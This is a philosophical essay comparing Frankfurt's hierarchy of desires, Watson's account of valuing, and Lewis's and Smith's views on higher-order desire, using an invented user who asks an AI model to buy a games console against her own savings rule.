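# Values, plans and the desire hierarchy: Watson and Bratman on what an assistant should serve in a divided user

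## A divided user and Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

People sometimes want something while wishing they didn't want it, or while thinking they would do better to leave it alone. Philosophers of action ask which of these attitudes is really the person's own. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a desire is a person's own when it is backed by a higher-order desire, which is a desire about her desires. Gary Watson replied in 1975 that the answer depends on what she values, and he later reprinted both papers in *Free Will* (Watson 1982). Michael Bratman has since pointed to the plans and policies by which a person organises her life over time. The dispute grew out of the problem of free will, and its usual examples are addiction and brainwashing. It also bears on AI assistants, because they take instructions from people who ask for conflicting things on different days.

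Lena, an invented user, tells her assistant in September that she is saving $400 a month for a course and that she buys nothing unplanned above $100 on weeknights. Late one Thursday in November, she tells it to order a $650 games console. The assistant cannot tell from her request whether she has forgotten the rule, has dropped it, or is knowingly breaking it.

Several attitudes lie behind Lena's two messages. She wants the console, she wants the course, and she has a rule about weeknights. She may also judge that the course is the better use of the money, and she may be somewhat annoyed with herself for wanting the console at all. The question is which of these attitudes an assistant should act on in order to do what Lena herself wants. An assistant that simply follows her latest message has already assumed an answer, and so has one that treats the September rule as binding.

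### Second-order volitions and three addicts

In his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt starts from the human ability to want to have, or not to have, particular desires. He thinks other animals lack this ability, though many want things and make choices, and some even appear to deliberate. A first-order desire is a desire for a thing or an action, such as wanting a drink. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. He uses "want" very loosely, so someone may want something without feeling anything about it, without knowing she wants it, or while wanting something else far more.

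Only some of a person's desires at a given moment move her to act. Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for the desire that moves her, or would move her, all the way to action. Her will in this sense can differ from her intention, since she may firmly intend to do one thing but do another because a contrary desire is stronger.

Frankfurt then distinguishes two ways of wanting to have a desire. A physician who treats addicts thinks he would help them better if he knew what it is like to crave the drug. He wants to have the craving but does not want to take the drug, and he may even arrange things so that he could not take it if the craving came. He has a second-order desire, but he does not want his will to change. Another man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him, which requires that he already want to concentrate. Frankfurt calls this second kind of attitude,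 a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves one to act, a second-order volition. He holds that having such volitions is essential to being a person.

Frankfurt uses the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions. Non-human animals with desires are wantons, as are very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants and wait for the right moment, but it does not care which of its desires prevails.

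Frankfurt illustrates this with drug addicts who share the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain from it, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on, which it never is. Both desires are literally his, yet he can say, and mean, that the force driving him to the drug is not his own. Frankfurt explains that the addict has identified himself with the desire to refrain, by forming a volition in its favour, and has withdrawn himself from the desire for the drug. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict, but he has no preference about which desire prevails. He acts on whichever is stronger, and he can neither win nor lose the struggle because he has no stake in it. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew the craving if it began to fade.

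The willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. Frankfurt holds that he still takes the drug freely, and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he wants the craving to move him. A desire can therefore be a person's own even if she could not have got rid of it. In Lena's case, ownership matters more than freedom of the will, because the issue is whose desire the order expresses, whether or not she could have had a different one.

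### The hierarchy and the console

On Thursday night Lena has two conflicting first-order desires, one for the console and one to keep saving. On the most natural reading of her September message, she also wants the desire to save to be the one that moves her. If she still wants that on Thursday, she is roughly in the position of the unwilling addict, though presumably without an irresistible craving. An assistant that places the order then fails her by the measure of the hierarchy, even though she asked for it. That measure depends on which desire she wants to win, not on the price, the hour or the strength of her wish. If she instead wanted the desire for the console to win, the order would be fully her own. If she had no preference, the hierarchy would give the assistant nothing to serve.

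That natural reading requires a good deal of inference. In September Lena talked about money, a course and weeknights, not about her desires. An assistant would have to infer her second-order volition from the rule, and it needs the volition she has on Thursday. Frankfurt compares what a person wants her will to be with the desire that moves her when she acts. If Lena's September volition has since lapsed, nothing in the 1971 paper gives it authority over a November order.

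Frankfurt also sets few requirements for a second-order volition. It need not express a moral view, and a person may form it capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. He counts it as an evaluation only in the sense that it is a preference. It need not involve a struggle either, since some people are moved by kindness whenever they want to be kind, without any forethought.

A person can also have desires about her second-order desires, and Frankfurt sees no theoretical limit to the series. If her second-order desires conflict badly enough, she may end up with no volition and watch her motives as a helpless bystander. He thinks a decisive commitment ends the series. Someone who wants, without reservation, to act on his desire to concentrate leaves no room for the further question of whether he wants to want that. Watson challenged this step in his reply, because a desire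 about desires is still one more desire. Frankfurt later spoke of a distinct attitude of "satisfaction", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*.

### Why the hierarchy attracts people

Frankfurt's account owes much of its appeal to two features. It does not treat the strongest desire as the truest one, so it can make sense of the unwilling addict's complaint that he lost to something in himself. It also sets no standard for what is worth wanting, so it doesn't imply that Lena is wrong if she cares more about consoles than courses. The lack of such a standard is an advantage for an assistant, which would otherwise need a theory of the good life before it could act on a request.

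Frankfurt also argued that his theory explains why people want free will and why they deny it to animals, as he thought any theory of free will should. A person whose will matches her second-order volitions has the satisfaction of a will that is her own, while a person whose will does not match them feels estranged from herself. Animals have no second-order volitions for their wills to match. He contrasted his theory with Roderick Chisholm's, on which a free agent starts a chain of causes that no earlier event caused. Frankfurt objected that Chisholm gives no reason to think that a man does this when he moves his hand but a rabbit does not when it moves its leg.

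There is a political attraction as well. Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar hierarchy in the 1970s, wanted to say which decisions deserve protection, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. A decision that accords with a person's self-consciously held values deserves protection from paternalistic interference even if others would have chosen differently. A weak-willed decision, against her better judgement and her conscious wish to do otherwise, may not. (As a description of motives this seems to fit Dworkin better; Frankfurt's 1971 paper is about personhood, freedom and responsibility.)

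That line of thought moves quickly from what counts as serving Lena to the separate question of what an assistant may do about it. Answering the first question means choosing a target, which is whatever the assistant treats as the measure of having served the user. Even if it were certain that Lena herself sides with saving on Thursday, it would remain open whether the assistant may refuse the order, hold it until morning, remind her of September, or simply place it. Writers on paternalism distinguish a strong form, which overrides the goals a person has autonomously chosen, from a weak form, which overrides a particular choice to help her reach those goals. Refusing Lena the console for the sake of her course would be weak paternalism, which still needs a justification.

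In a 2020 article in the *Philosophical Review*, David Enoch draws a related distinction within the value of autonomy, between non-alienation, roughly living in keeping with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, roughly having the last word over one's life. Placing the order might fail Lena on non-alienation, and refusing it might fail her on sovereignty. Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman have most to offer on what would count as serving her, which is the question here.

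### Autonomy and the coherence accounts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of autonomy. Moral autonomy, which goes back to Kant, is the capacity to give oneself the moral law. A person has political autonomy if other people respect her decisions and take them into account. She has personal autonomy if she can make up her own mind and act accordingly, and this usually doesn't depend on whether her choice is morally good. This third sense is the one that matters for Lena's relation to her own motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the general idea as being one's own person, which means living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that do not come from manipulative or distorting outside forces.

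The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* defines autonomy as the capacity to critically assess one's basic desires and values, revise them, and act on those one endorses on reflection. This definition relies on the distinction between first-order and higher-order desires, so anyone who adopts it before comparing Frankfurt with his critics has already conceded part of Frankfurt's case. Defining autonomy as "self-government" is vaguer, and so fairer to all sides.

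Watson's 1975 paper is about free agency, but later writers grouped it with Frankfurt's and Bratman's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls such accounts "coherentist". On these accounts, a person governs her own action if and only if her motive moves her because it coheres with some mental state that represents her point of view on the action. If she repudiates an action while doing it, the action is not hers in the way self-government requires.

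A common name for that point of view is her standpoint, the attitudes that settle where she herself stands when her motives conflict. The idea owes much to Frankfurt's phrase "where (if anywhere) the person himself stands", which Bratman (2017) takes up in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*. For Bratman, a person governs herself at a given time only if her standpoint guides her choice and is coherent enough to amount to a clear place where she stands. On some nights Lena may have no such place, a possibility that Frankfurt's "if anywhere" leaves open.

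Theories in this family differ over which attitudes make up a person's standpoint. The early Frankfurt picks her highest-order desires about which first-order desires move her. Watson picks her judgements about which actions are most worth performing, and Bratman also requires harmony with her longer-term plans. Other writers appeal to what she cares about or to her character. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a second-order volition is an attitude towards one's own motives, whereas Watson's judgement is about the action and only by implication about the motives behind it. Writers also label the theories differently. Anderson (2008), in *Disputing Autonomy*, classes Frankfurt and Bratman together as "structural" hierarchical theorists and contrasts them with "procedural" ones such as Dworkin.

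Critics doubt that coherence is either necessary or sufficient for self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even a weak-willed person authorises what she does, since she is accountable for it while believing she has good reason to act otherwise. On this view, Lena can order the console against everything she stands for and still govern herself in a minimal way. This objection weakens coherence as a test of responsibility more than as a target for an assistant. To serve Lena well, an assistant needs to know what she stands for, but it doesn't need to decide whether she is to blame for what she did on Thursday.

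The doubt about sufficiency is harder to set aside. Strict coherence accounts ignore where a person's attitudes came from, so a person would count as fully self-governing even if a hypnotist had implanted both a desire and the second-order volition that matches it. Watson raised this objection against Frankfurt in 1982, using the citizens of *Brave New World*, who might well have the wills they want. He conceded in a footnote that it applies equally to his own account. An assistant that talks to Lena every day could influence her in a similar but milder way, and end up serving a preference that it had produced.

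John Christman's remedy is a historical condition: a person acts autonomously on a desire only if she would not reject it after reflecting on how she came to have it. This condition can supplement an account based on higher-order desires, values or plans, so it does not help to choose between them.

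## Watson's account of acting on what one values

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) agrees with Frankfurt that a person's strongest desire may not be what she herself wants. But he traces the difference to what she values, and gives her desires about her desires only a secondary role. He starts from the familiar view that a person is free to the extent that she can do or get what she wants. He thinks this is broadly right, but it has trouble with addictions, manias and phobias. Anyone who does something intentionally was surely able to do it, so on this view every intentional action seems to count as free, and a kleptomaniac steals as freely as an ordinary thief.

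Isaiah Berlin had raised a similar objection to compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. If determinism is true, he asked, what reason is there to hold ordinary people responsible that would not apply equally to kleptomaniacs? Some philosophers concluded that a free action must break the chain of causes. Watson replies that determinism has nothing to do with the kleptomaniac's trouble, since his desires to steal might arise randomly. His thefts seem unfree because those desires move him independently of what he judges worth doing. His own will keeps him from doing what he most wants by moving him to do something else.

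This reply depends on a sense of "most wants" in which people can fail to do what they most want. An obvious measure of a desire's strength is whether the person acts on it. By that measure, a kleptomaniac who steals wanted to steal more than he wanted anything else, so he can't have most wanted to leave the goods on the shelf. Watson suspects that the measure is trivial, because it explains nothing to say that someone acted on a desire because it was her strongest, but he still needs to supply the other sense.

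### Hume, Plato and the starting numbers

Watson contrasts two pictures of practical reasoning. On David Hume's picture, reason establishes what is true and false and cannot supply a motive. Someone can use reason to work out how to satisfy the desires they already have, but not to decide what to desire in the first place. On Plato's picture, reason is itself a source of motivation, and the desires that come from it are desires for the good.

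Watson restates the contrast in terms of decision theory. A decision-maker gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, multiplies that number by the probability that an action will lead to the outcome, and adds up the results to find the action's expected desirability. On the Humean picture, she uses reason for the probabilities and the arithmetic, and would use it the same way whatever the desirability numbers were. On the Platonic picture, she also uses reason to decide what those numbers should be.

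Watson thinks there is a real psychological difference between thinking something good and merely wanting it, not just a quarrel over the word "reason". He holds that to think something good is already to want it to some degree, but that a person can want something without thinking it good at all. The phrase "what she most wants" can therefore mean either the object of her strongest desire or the thing she ranks highest, and the two may differ.

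Watson takes little more than this from Plato. His account requires people to have independent sources of motivation, some in their judgements of what is good and some elsewhere. He also concludes that wanting to do something does not by itself give a person a reason to do it, which Hume would have rejected. He names R. B. Perry as an opponent, because Perry held that anything a person takes an interest in thereby has value. If Perry were right, Lena's craving for the console would be enough to make it something she values.

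### How desire and value come apart

Sometimes a person wants something she doesn't value at all. Watson imagines a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The mother sees nothing good in drowning the child, so she is not weighing some good in it against stronger reasons not to do it.

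These are passing impulses, but Watson thinks people can be estranged from lasting desires too. He compares two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy would be the most fulfilling life for him. He weighed the value of sex and thinks he is giving up something worthwhile for something better. The other regards his sexual inclinations as the devil's work. He doesn't count them as even a weak reason to have sex, and he thinks he loses nothing by abstaining.

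An unsatisfied desire can make someone miserable. Watson points out that this gives her a reason to get rid of the desire, and that a cold shower or a tranquilliser might do that as well as satisfying it would. If Lena's only reason to buy the console is that she won't sleep until she stops thinking about it, then buying it is one of several possible remedies, and an expensive one.

Watson admits that, apart from passing impulses, people may rarely want something they see no value in. Even the man who blames the devil for his sexual desires might have to admit that sex would be pleasant, though Watson doubts it would be if the man were anxious enough. He also doubts that pleasure is good no matter what someone takes pleasure in. More ordinarily, a person sees some value in two things but has a stronger desire for the one she values less.

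Lena's conflict is probably of this ordinary kind. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, she values the course at 8 and the console at 3, but tonight the course's pull on her is 4 and the console's is 9. (Watson gives no such figures.) She isn't like the squash player, since she thinks a console is worth having. If she had to choose one, she would judge the course better but order the console. The values can't be compared with the pulls, so it doesn't matter that the console's pull of 9 is a larger number than the course's value of 8.

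### The valuational and motivational systems

In Watson's terms, a person's valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs and probability estimates, yield her judgements of what to do all things considered. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that move her to act. She acts freely to the extent that the same considerations determine both her judgement and her action. On Thursday night Lena's two systems conflict, and her order for the console comes from her motivational system.

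The factual beliefs in this definition can change which choice a person's values support. The $650 for the console is a little over a month and a half of Lena's saving, so buying it need not mean giving up the course. Suppose the two values add up, she is sure to enjoy the console, and she has a 90 percent chance of affording the course in time if she keeps saving. Saving is then worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If the purchase would cut her chance to 40 percent, buying is worth 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2, and she should judge that it is better to save. If it would cut her chance to 70 percent, buying is worth 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6, and she should judge that it is better to buy.

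An assistant can help with this calculation without taking sides. If Lena has misread the enrolment deadline, the assistant can correct her, which may change her judgement without changing her values. So the assistant can't infer what she judges best on Thursday just from knowing that she values the course more than the console.

The two systems must largely overlap, because valuing something involves wanting it. Watson says that if a person never felt inclined to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, that would count against her holding it. Lena's September message is therefore only part of the evidence about her values. Two months of regular transfers to her savings account would support it, and two months without any would cast some doubt on it. One purchase at the end of a long Thursday would prove very little, since a person can hold a value without always acting on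 it.

Watson says in a footnote that his distinction does not separate weakness of will from psychological compulsion. In both cases a person acts against her judgement, and telling them apart would require further work on the idea of a desire's strength. He also concedes in the main text that more argument is needed to show that people who act unfreely are unable to do what they value. So even if Lena's order is a clear case of acting on a desire while still judging another course better, it doesn't follow that she couldn't have closed the shop's website and gone to bed.

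Watson expects the two systems to disagree somewhat in every person. Only God, as traditionally conceived, would be free without qualification, because his judgement alone would motivate him. Non-human animals, as people normally think of them, also have a single source of motivation, in appetite and perhaps passion. Human beings are motivated by both judgement and appetite, and Watson calls them "only more or less free agents, typically less".

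### What counts as a value

A description of what someone wants does not reveal whether she values it. A person may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished or because she enjoys eating, and all three may be true at once. Watson concludes that values differ from mere desires in where the wanting comes from and what part it plays among the person's other desires and ends. The same request, "Order the console", could express boredom or a considered view that Lena has been working too hard and needs some fun.

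Watson rejects the idea that pleasures are suspect and self-denial is authentic. People value food and sex largely because they have appetites for them, and they would think it a loss if their hunger were removed and they were fed tasteless capsules. Activities that spring from appetite may be among the most worthwhile parts of a person's life. An assistant would misapply Watson's account if it treated Lena's evenings of gaming as mere impulse just because she enjoys them.

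Not everything that restrains a person belongs to her values. Watson describes someone who feels guilty at the thought of moving away from her family, although her reluctance comes only from her upbringing and not from any present judgement about her duties or interests. Someone else has learned to think that divorce should always be avoided, and still recoils from it though she sees no justification for staying married. Such aversions are easy to mistake for values because people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they go against them. But they persist whatever the person now judges, as hunger does, so Watson places them with the appetites. A person with a puritan upbringing may judge that sexual pleasure is worth pursuing and still feel inhibited about it.

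The same could be true of Lena's rule about weeknights. Perhaps she learned from thrifty parents that buying things in the evening is shameful, and would see no point in the rule if she thought about it. If she then felt bad about ordering the console, her guilt would not show that the order went against her values. An assistant that gave extra weight to whichever attitude sounded more like conscience could end up enforcing her parents' views.

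Watson admits that it is hard to define valuing without circularity. He proposes that a person's values are the principles and ends that she articulates, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as definitive of a good, fulfilling and defensible life. The moment must be cool partly because a desire can temporarily affect what someone is inclined to call good. It is harder for anyone else to check whether she is deceiving herself. Lena may have been calm when she typed out her savings plan in September, but she may also have been describing the person she would like others to think she is.

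The definition allows the cool moment to come at any time, whether before the temptation, on Friday morning, or even on Thursday night if Lena is calm enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the judgements that make up a person's point of view, on Watson's account, as either contemporaneous or long-term. So Lena's September statement has no special standing just because it came first. It is evidence of what she would say now if she were thinking coolly, but a calm statement from last week would usually be better evidence.

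According to the study questions in Oxford University Press' *Gary Watson*, some philosophers worry that the account demands too much thought of people with limited capacities for evaluation, such as children or people with Alzheimer's disease. Many others may also struggle to meet its demand that people articulate their values. Watson softens this demand by calling the idea that most people have coherent life plans something of a fiction. He thinks everyone has more or less long-term aims, and principles they are willing to defend, and he identifies their values with these. On this reading, Lena doesn't need a theory of the good life, but she needs to be able to say something in favour of the course beyond the fact that she wants it. Watson later came to doubt that valuing something always amounts to judging it good.

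### The regress objection to Frankfurt

In Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires, the unwilling addict's desire to refrain counts as his own because he has a second-order volition to act on it. Watson's case against Frankfurt starts by asking why that volition should make the difference, since it is itself a desire. If two desires are already competing to move the addict, a desire that one of them win only adds a third competitor. That it is about another desire doesn't explain why it should be more his own than the other two.

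Watson points out that someone could be as indifferent to her second-order desires as Frankfurt's wanton is to his first-order ones. Suppose Lena wants her desire to save to prevail, but also wants to be the sort of person whose sudden enthusiasms prevail. She may not care which of these second-order desires wins. If caring means having a third-order desire in favour of one of them, we can ask whether she cares if that desire wins, and then ask the same about any fourth-order desire that backs it.

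Frankfurt relied on a decisive commitment to end this series, but Watson thinks this doesn't help on either reading of "commitment". If the commitment is merely a refusal to go any higher, it is arbitrary, because Lena could as well have refused one level earlier or later. If the commitment is what makes a desire her own, the levels don't explain why the desire is hers, and she could just as well commit herself directly to a course of action without forming second-order volitions.

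Seven years later, in the introduction to *Free Will*, Watson restated the point, writing that higher-order desires have no special authority unless the person also identifies with them. Frankfurt had hoped to use higher-order desires to explain identification, but Watson thinks the explanation has to run the other way.

Even if Watson's objection is right, second-order volitions may still be important and a good guide to where a person stands. The unwilling addict's wish to be moved by his desire to refrain is excellent evidence that he is against taking the drug. Watson denies only that the wish is what makes him against it.

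*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) follows Frankfurt's replies through two later essays. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt conceded that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" but denied that ending the series had to be arbitrary. He compared it to checking a sum, which someone could do for ever but has good reason to stop doing once her results agree and she expects no conflict from further checks. A person can likewise stop reflecting on her desires when she finds no conflict and expects none.

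This is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, though it may concede more to Watson than Frankfurt intended. A person stops checking a sum because she has reason to believe that the answer is right. If Lena stops reflecting because she has reason to believe that saving is right, then her judgement about saving has settled the matter, as Watson says it should. If she stops only because no conflicting desire has arisen, the comparison with arithmetic is much weaker, since agreement among her desires is not obviously evidence of anything else.

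In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt relied instead on satisfaction, by which he meant the absence of any tendency to change one's psychic condition. Being satisfied does not require a further belief, feeling or decision, so there is no further attitude to question. Rostbøll, in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, allows that this may solve the regress problem. Peeters thinks it does, but with a serious drawback. He draws on David Velleman's point that a person may fail to resist her desires because she is depressed, and adds that boredom or laziness could have the same effect.

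Frankfurt's later view also moved further from Watson's. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he came to understand identification as acceptance, so a person can identify with a desire that she thinks is trivial and doesn't approve of. Suppose that after a bad autumn Lena no longer resists buying things on weeknights, though she still thinks, whenever she considers it, that the money would be better spent on the course. If she has no tendency to want things otherwise, her desire for the console is her own by Frankfurt's later test, but on Watson's account ordering it still goes against what she values.

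### Evaluation comes first

Watson thinks Frankfurt is wrong to start with a person's desires. In Frankfurt's picture, a person finds herself with first-order desires and then forms volitions about which of them should move her. Watson replies that people often come to value things they had not previously wanted. They usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, which is a question about the world and their options in it rather than about which of their desires should move them.

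In September, for example, Lena may have read about the course, thought about what it would let her do, and decided that it was worth $400 a month. She may have had no desire to take it before then. Her evaluation produced the desire, and probably also a second-order volition, since whatever makes saving the best thing to do is also a reason to want her desire to save to outweigh competing desires. Watson therefore accepts that second-order volitions usually accompany practical judgements. But the desire to save has its special status because it comes from her judgement, and it would have that status even if she had never thought about her desires.

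This order of explanation makes an assistant's work somewhat easier. On Watson's account, the assistant can start with what Lena said about money and weeknights, because people mostly talk about what is worth doing and rarely about which of their desires should prevail. Frankfurt's account required it to infer from those remarks what she wanted her will to be.

Watson's claim is about what people generally do, and there are exceptions. Someone trying to stop smoking, for example, may think more about her craving than about cigarettes. David Lewis later argued that valuing a thing is a kind of second-order desire, which would bring the two accounts much closer together if true. Watson's 1975 argument depends on a real difference between judging that a course is worth saving for and wanting to want to save.

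### Why the same regress does not reach values

If Watson can ask why a second-order desire should speak for Lena, someone can ask the same about her values. Watson answers that her valuational system is her standpoint, the point of view from which she judges everything else, and that she cannot coherently dissociate herself from all of it at once. To reject one of her ends, she has to judge that it isn't worth pursuing, and she can only judge that in light of other ends she still accepts. Lena might turn against thrift because it has made her mean with her friends, but then she is relying on the value she places on friendship. If she rejected all her values at once, she would have no standpoint left, and Watson says she would lose her identity as an agent.

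Values also differ from desires in that a person cannot sincerely repudiate an end and still value it, whereas she can repudiate a desire and still have it, as the unwilling addict does. She therefore cannot be a wanton about her own values, or at least not about all of them, because being indifferent to whether something is worth pursuing is a way of not valuing it. This seems to be the strongest reason for preferring values to higher-order desires as a guide to where a person stands.

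Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, doubts that the regress has stopped. Watson defines values partly as what a person regards as definitive of a "defensible" life, and Piper objects that calling an end defensible does not make it so. Watson would have to explain to whom the life is defensible, and under what conditions. Piper thinks that without this explanation, nothing prevents someone from naming howling at the moon as her highest end.

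Piper's objection is strongest if Watson meant to show that a person's values are justified, but he can explain why they are hers without showing this. A woman who calmly and honestly believed that howling at the moon was the best use of her evenings would be odd, and perhaps mistaken, but an assistant that booked her a cabin in the hills would be serving what she valued. The assistant can likewise use Watson's account to identify Lena's values, though the account does not establish that they are justified.

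By 1982, Watson had suggested that free will also involves the capacity to reflect critically on one's values and change them as a result. This requirement would help explain what is wrong with indoctrination. But he admitted that the idea of practical thought "remains dark", and that without a clear grasp of it we can't be clear about how indoctrination differs from other ways of acquiring values.

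A person may have more than one standpoint, and a standpoint may not be fully determinate. Watson allows for ultimate conflicts, and for matters on which a person doesn't know what to say. He is inclined to think that if the split is severe enough, having more than one standpoint amounts to having none. Most people's conflicts are milder. But Lena might calmly judge in September that the course matters most, calmly judge in October that she has given up too much of her free time for it, and be unable to say in November which she still believes. She would then have no settled ranking of the console and the course for an assistant to find.

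## Whether valuing is a kind of higher-order desire

Watson's alternative to Frankfurt works only if valuing differs from having a desire about one's desires. But David Lewis argued in 1989 that to value something is to desire to desire it. If Lewis is right, Watson's valuational system is a set of second-order desires, and Watson's regress objection to Frankfurt applies to his own account.

Lewis made the proposal in his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium with Smith and Johnston. His main aim was to say what values are, not to explain divided minds. In the summary of a later reprint, Lewis (1999) defines a value as something that "we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value". By ideal conditions he meant, roughly, the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. So if vividly imagining the coursework would put Lena off, she can value the course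 now even though it isn't a value. His definition needs an account of valuing, and that account threatens Watson's view.

### Why Lewis moves up to the second order

Lewis considers feelings, beliefs and desires, and hopes that one of them will be enough to account for valuing. He quickly rules out feelings because they vary too much. Lena may feel excited when she reads the syllabus, bored when she fills in the application and nothing much when she sets up the monthly transfer, and still value the course throughout.

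The obvious belief to choose would be the belief that the thing is a value. But Lewis's definition would then be circular, since a value would be whatever people would believe to be a value. He also has an objection that covers other beliefs. Valuing is by its nature a favourable attitude, but on the Humean picture a person can hold any belief while wanting anything or nothing. If valuing were only a belief, people might have turned out to be indifferent to everything they value, or even opposed to it. (Watson, following Plato, would reject that premise.)

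That leaves desire. Some people, through luck or strength of will, desire exactly what they want to desire, and Lewis grants that for them valuing a thing may be the same as desiring it. But his addict desires a euphoric daze without valuing it, and might hate himself for desiring it even if the drug had no costs or risks. He doesn't desire an ordinary, sober state of mind, but he wishes he did.

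The addict desires the daze but doesn't value it, and he values sobriety but doesn't desire it, so valuing isn't first-order desire. Second-order desire matches what he values in both cases, because he wants not to desire the daze and wants to desire sobriety. Lewis concludes that the addict values what he desires to desire.

The proposal also accounts well for apathy. In the symposium, Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness, illness or despair can leave someone less motivated to seek what is good, even though she sees as much good in it as before. If Lena is too worn out in November to want the course but wishes she still wanted it, Lewis can say she values it.

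Lewis does this without giving up the Humean picture. According to *What Would Lewis Do?*, his theory of rational decision requires people to maximise expected value given their beliefs. "Value" here measures how much a person desires each outcome, so an addict could choose rationally by this standard and still take a drug he doesn't value in the ordinary sense. Reason doesn't set the strength of these desires, though Watson's Platonic picture requires it to. For Lewis, valuing is itself a desire, with another desire as its object.

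### Wanting to have a desire without valuing its object

Frankfurt's physician, who wants to crave a drug but not to take it, is a counterexample to the simple formula, and so is a man who is merely curious about what a craving is like. Lena might also wish she wanted the course because her partner admires ambitious people, but that isn't a way of valuing it.

Lewis has two possible replies. He can count only intrinsic second-order desires, that is, desires to have a desire for its own sake. This excludes the physician, who wants the craving as a means to better treatment. He can also borrow Frankfurt's stronger notion and require that the person want the desire to move her to act. This excludes someone who wants a craving purely as a new experience and doesn't want it to lead him to the drug.

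However, restricting the account to intrinsic desires may exclude too much. Lena presumably wants to want the course because she thinks it worth taking, in line with Watson's claim that evaluation usually produces second-order volitions. If the physician's desire doesn't count because it rests on something else, hers may not count either. Lewis could answer that wanting something for a reason is different from wanting it as a means. Lena wants to want the course because she thinks it worth wanting, not because she would gain anything from having the desire. That distinction is fair, but it makes her view of the course's worth the source of her second-order desire, and Watson would say that this view is her valuing.

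The blog post *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008) raises a puzzle about explaining the addict's second-order desire as instrumental. On this explanation, he wants to lose his desire for heroin because that would help him get good health, which he also wants. But his desire for heroin is stronger than his desire for health, so by the same reasoning he should want even more to lose his desire for health, which gets in the way of the heroin.

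Suppose the addict's desire for heroin has a strength of 9 and his desire for health a strength of 4, and that each day he satisfies one or the other. He now takes heroin on 95 days in 100, for a total satisfaction of 95 × 9 + 5 × 4 = 875. If he lost the craving, he would have 100 healthy days, for a total of 400 measured by his present desires. If he lost his desire for health, he would have 100 days of heroin, for a total of 900. Losing the craving would therefore satisfy his present first-order desires less than losing his desire for health or staying as he is.

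So the unwilling addict's wish to be rid of his craving must have some other source. Lewis can call it a basic desire about what to desire. The blog post presumes that it isn't "an intrinsic, brute desire", and Watson would trace it to the addict's judgement that the drug is not worth taking. The puzzle doesn't settle which view is right, but it shows that Lewis can't build values out of first-order desires and means–end reasoning alone.

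*Wanting to Want*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a harder case, in which a man raised to believe that homosexuality is wrong desperately wants to lose his attraction to his neighbour. One suggestion is that he wants to do the right thing and is mistaken about what that is, and that he has no real second-order desire to lose the attraction. On this view, the conflict would disappear if he learned that homosexuality isn't wrong.

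Many readers will feel that the attraction is the real him, but this is weak evidence against Lewis. The Experimental Philosophy Blog reports that when someone rejects a desire to do something good, people tend to count that desire as part of her true self. They seem to judge things other than people in much the same way. If an academic paper contains one valuable idea and a lot of pointless material, they tend to see the idea as its essence. So people's sense of what someone "really" wants may partly reflect what they themselves approve of.

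A variation on the case avoids this difficulty by relying on the man's own opinion. Suppose he does change his mind, and now sees nothing wrong with his attraction. Out of habit, he may still wish it away whenever he notices it. That wish no longer serves any further aim, so it is intrinsic, and he may want to act on other desires instead. But he no longer values being without the attraction, and would say that the wish is left over from his childhood. Watson seems right that a person can't sincerely repudiate an end and still value it, and this is not true of second-order desires. This looks like the best reason to think that a desire to desire something is not enough for valuing it.

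### Valuing without thinking about one's desires

It also seems possible to value something without having any desire about one's desires. A woman who visits a sick friend every week may value the visits and think about the friend, the bus timetable and what to bring, without ever considering whether she wants to want to go.

Lewis can reply, as Frankfurt could, that desires need not be conscious. The woman's second-order desire might only become apparent if someone offered her a pill that would remove all concern for her friend, and she would probably be horrified at the offer. But her horror doesn't show that the second-order desire is intrinsic. It may come from a first-order concern for her friend, who would be lonely if she stopped visiting.

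To separate the two, suppose the pill comes with a guarantee that the friend will have just as much company and affection from other people. I suspect most people would still refuse it, because part of what they value in a friendship is their own care for the friend. The river volunteer might gladly take the pill if the river would stay clean without her, because she could stop caring about it and have her Saturdays back. The intrinsic version of Lewis's account would then imply that she never valued a clean river, even though she thought it worth years of Saturdays. If Lewis replied that she only desired it, he would no longer be describing what people ordinarily mean by valuing.

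Together with the case of the leftover wish, this suggests that valuing and higher-order desire can each occur without the other. Watson's account therefore remains distinct from Frankfurt's. Watson may still be wrong about what valuing is, since it may involve emotion and attention as well as judgement, or may be a policy, as Bratman proposes.

### Why stop at the second level?

Michael Smith, another of the symposium's contributors, raised a different objection in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. He argued that even if Lewis is right that valuing is some kind of higher-order desire, choosing the second level is arbitrary, because identifying valuing with any one level is as plausible as with any other. People can also have third-order desires, and what someone desires to desire to desire may differ from what she desires to desire.

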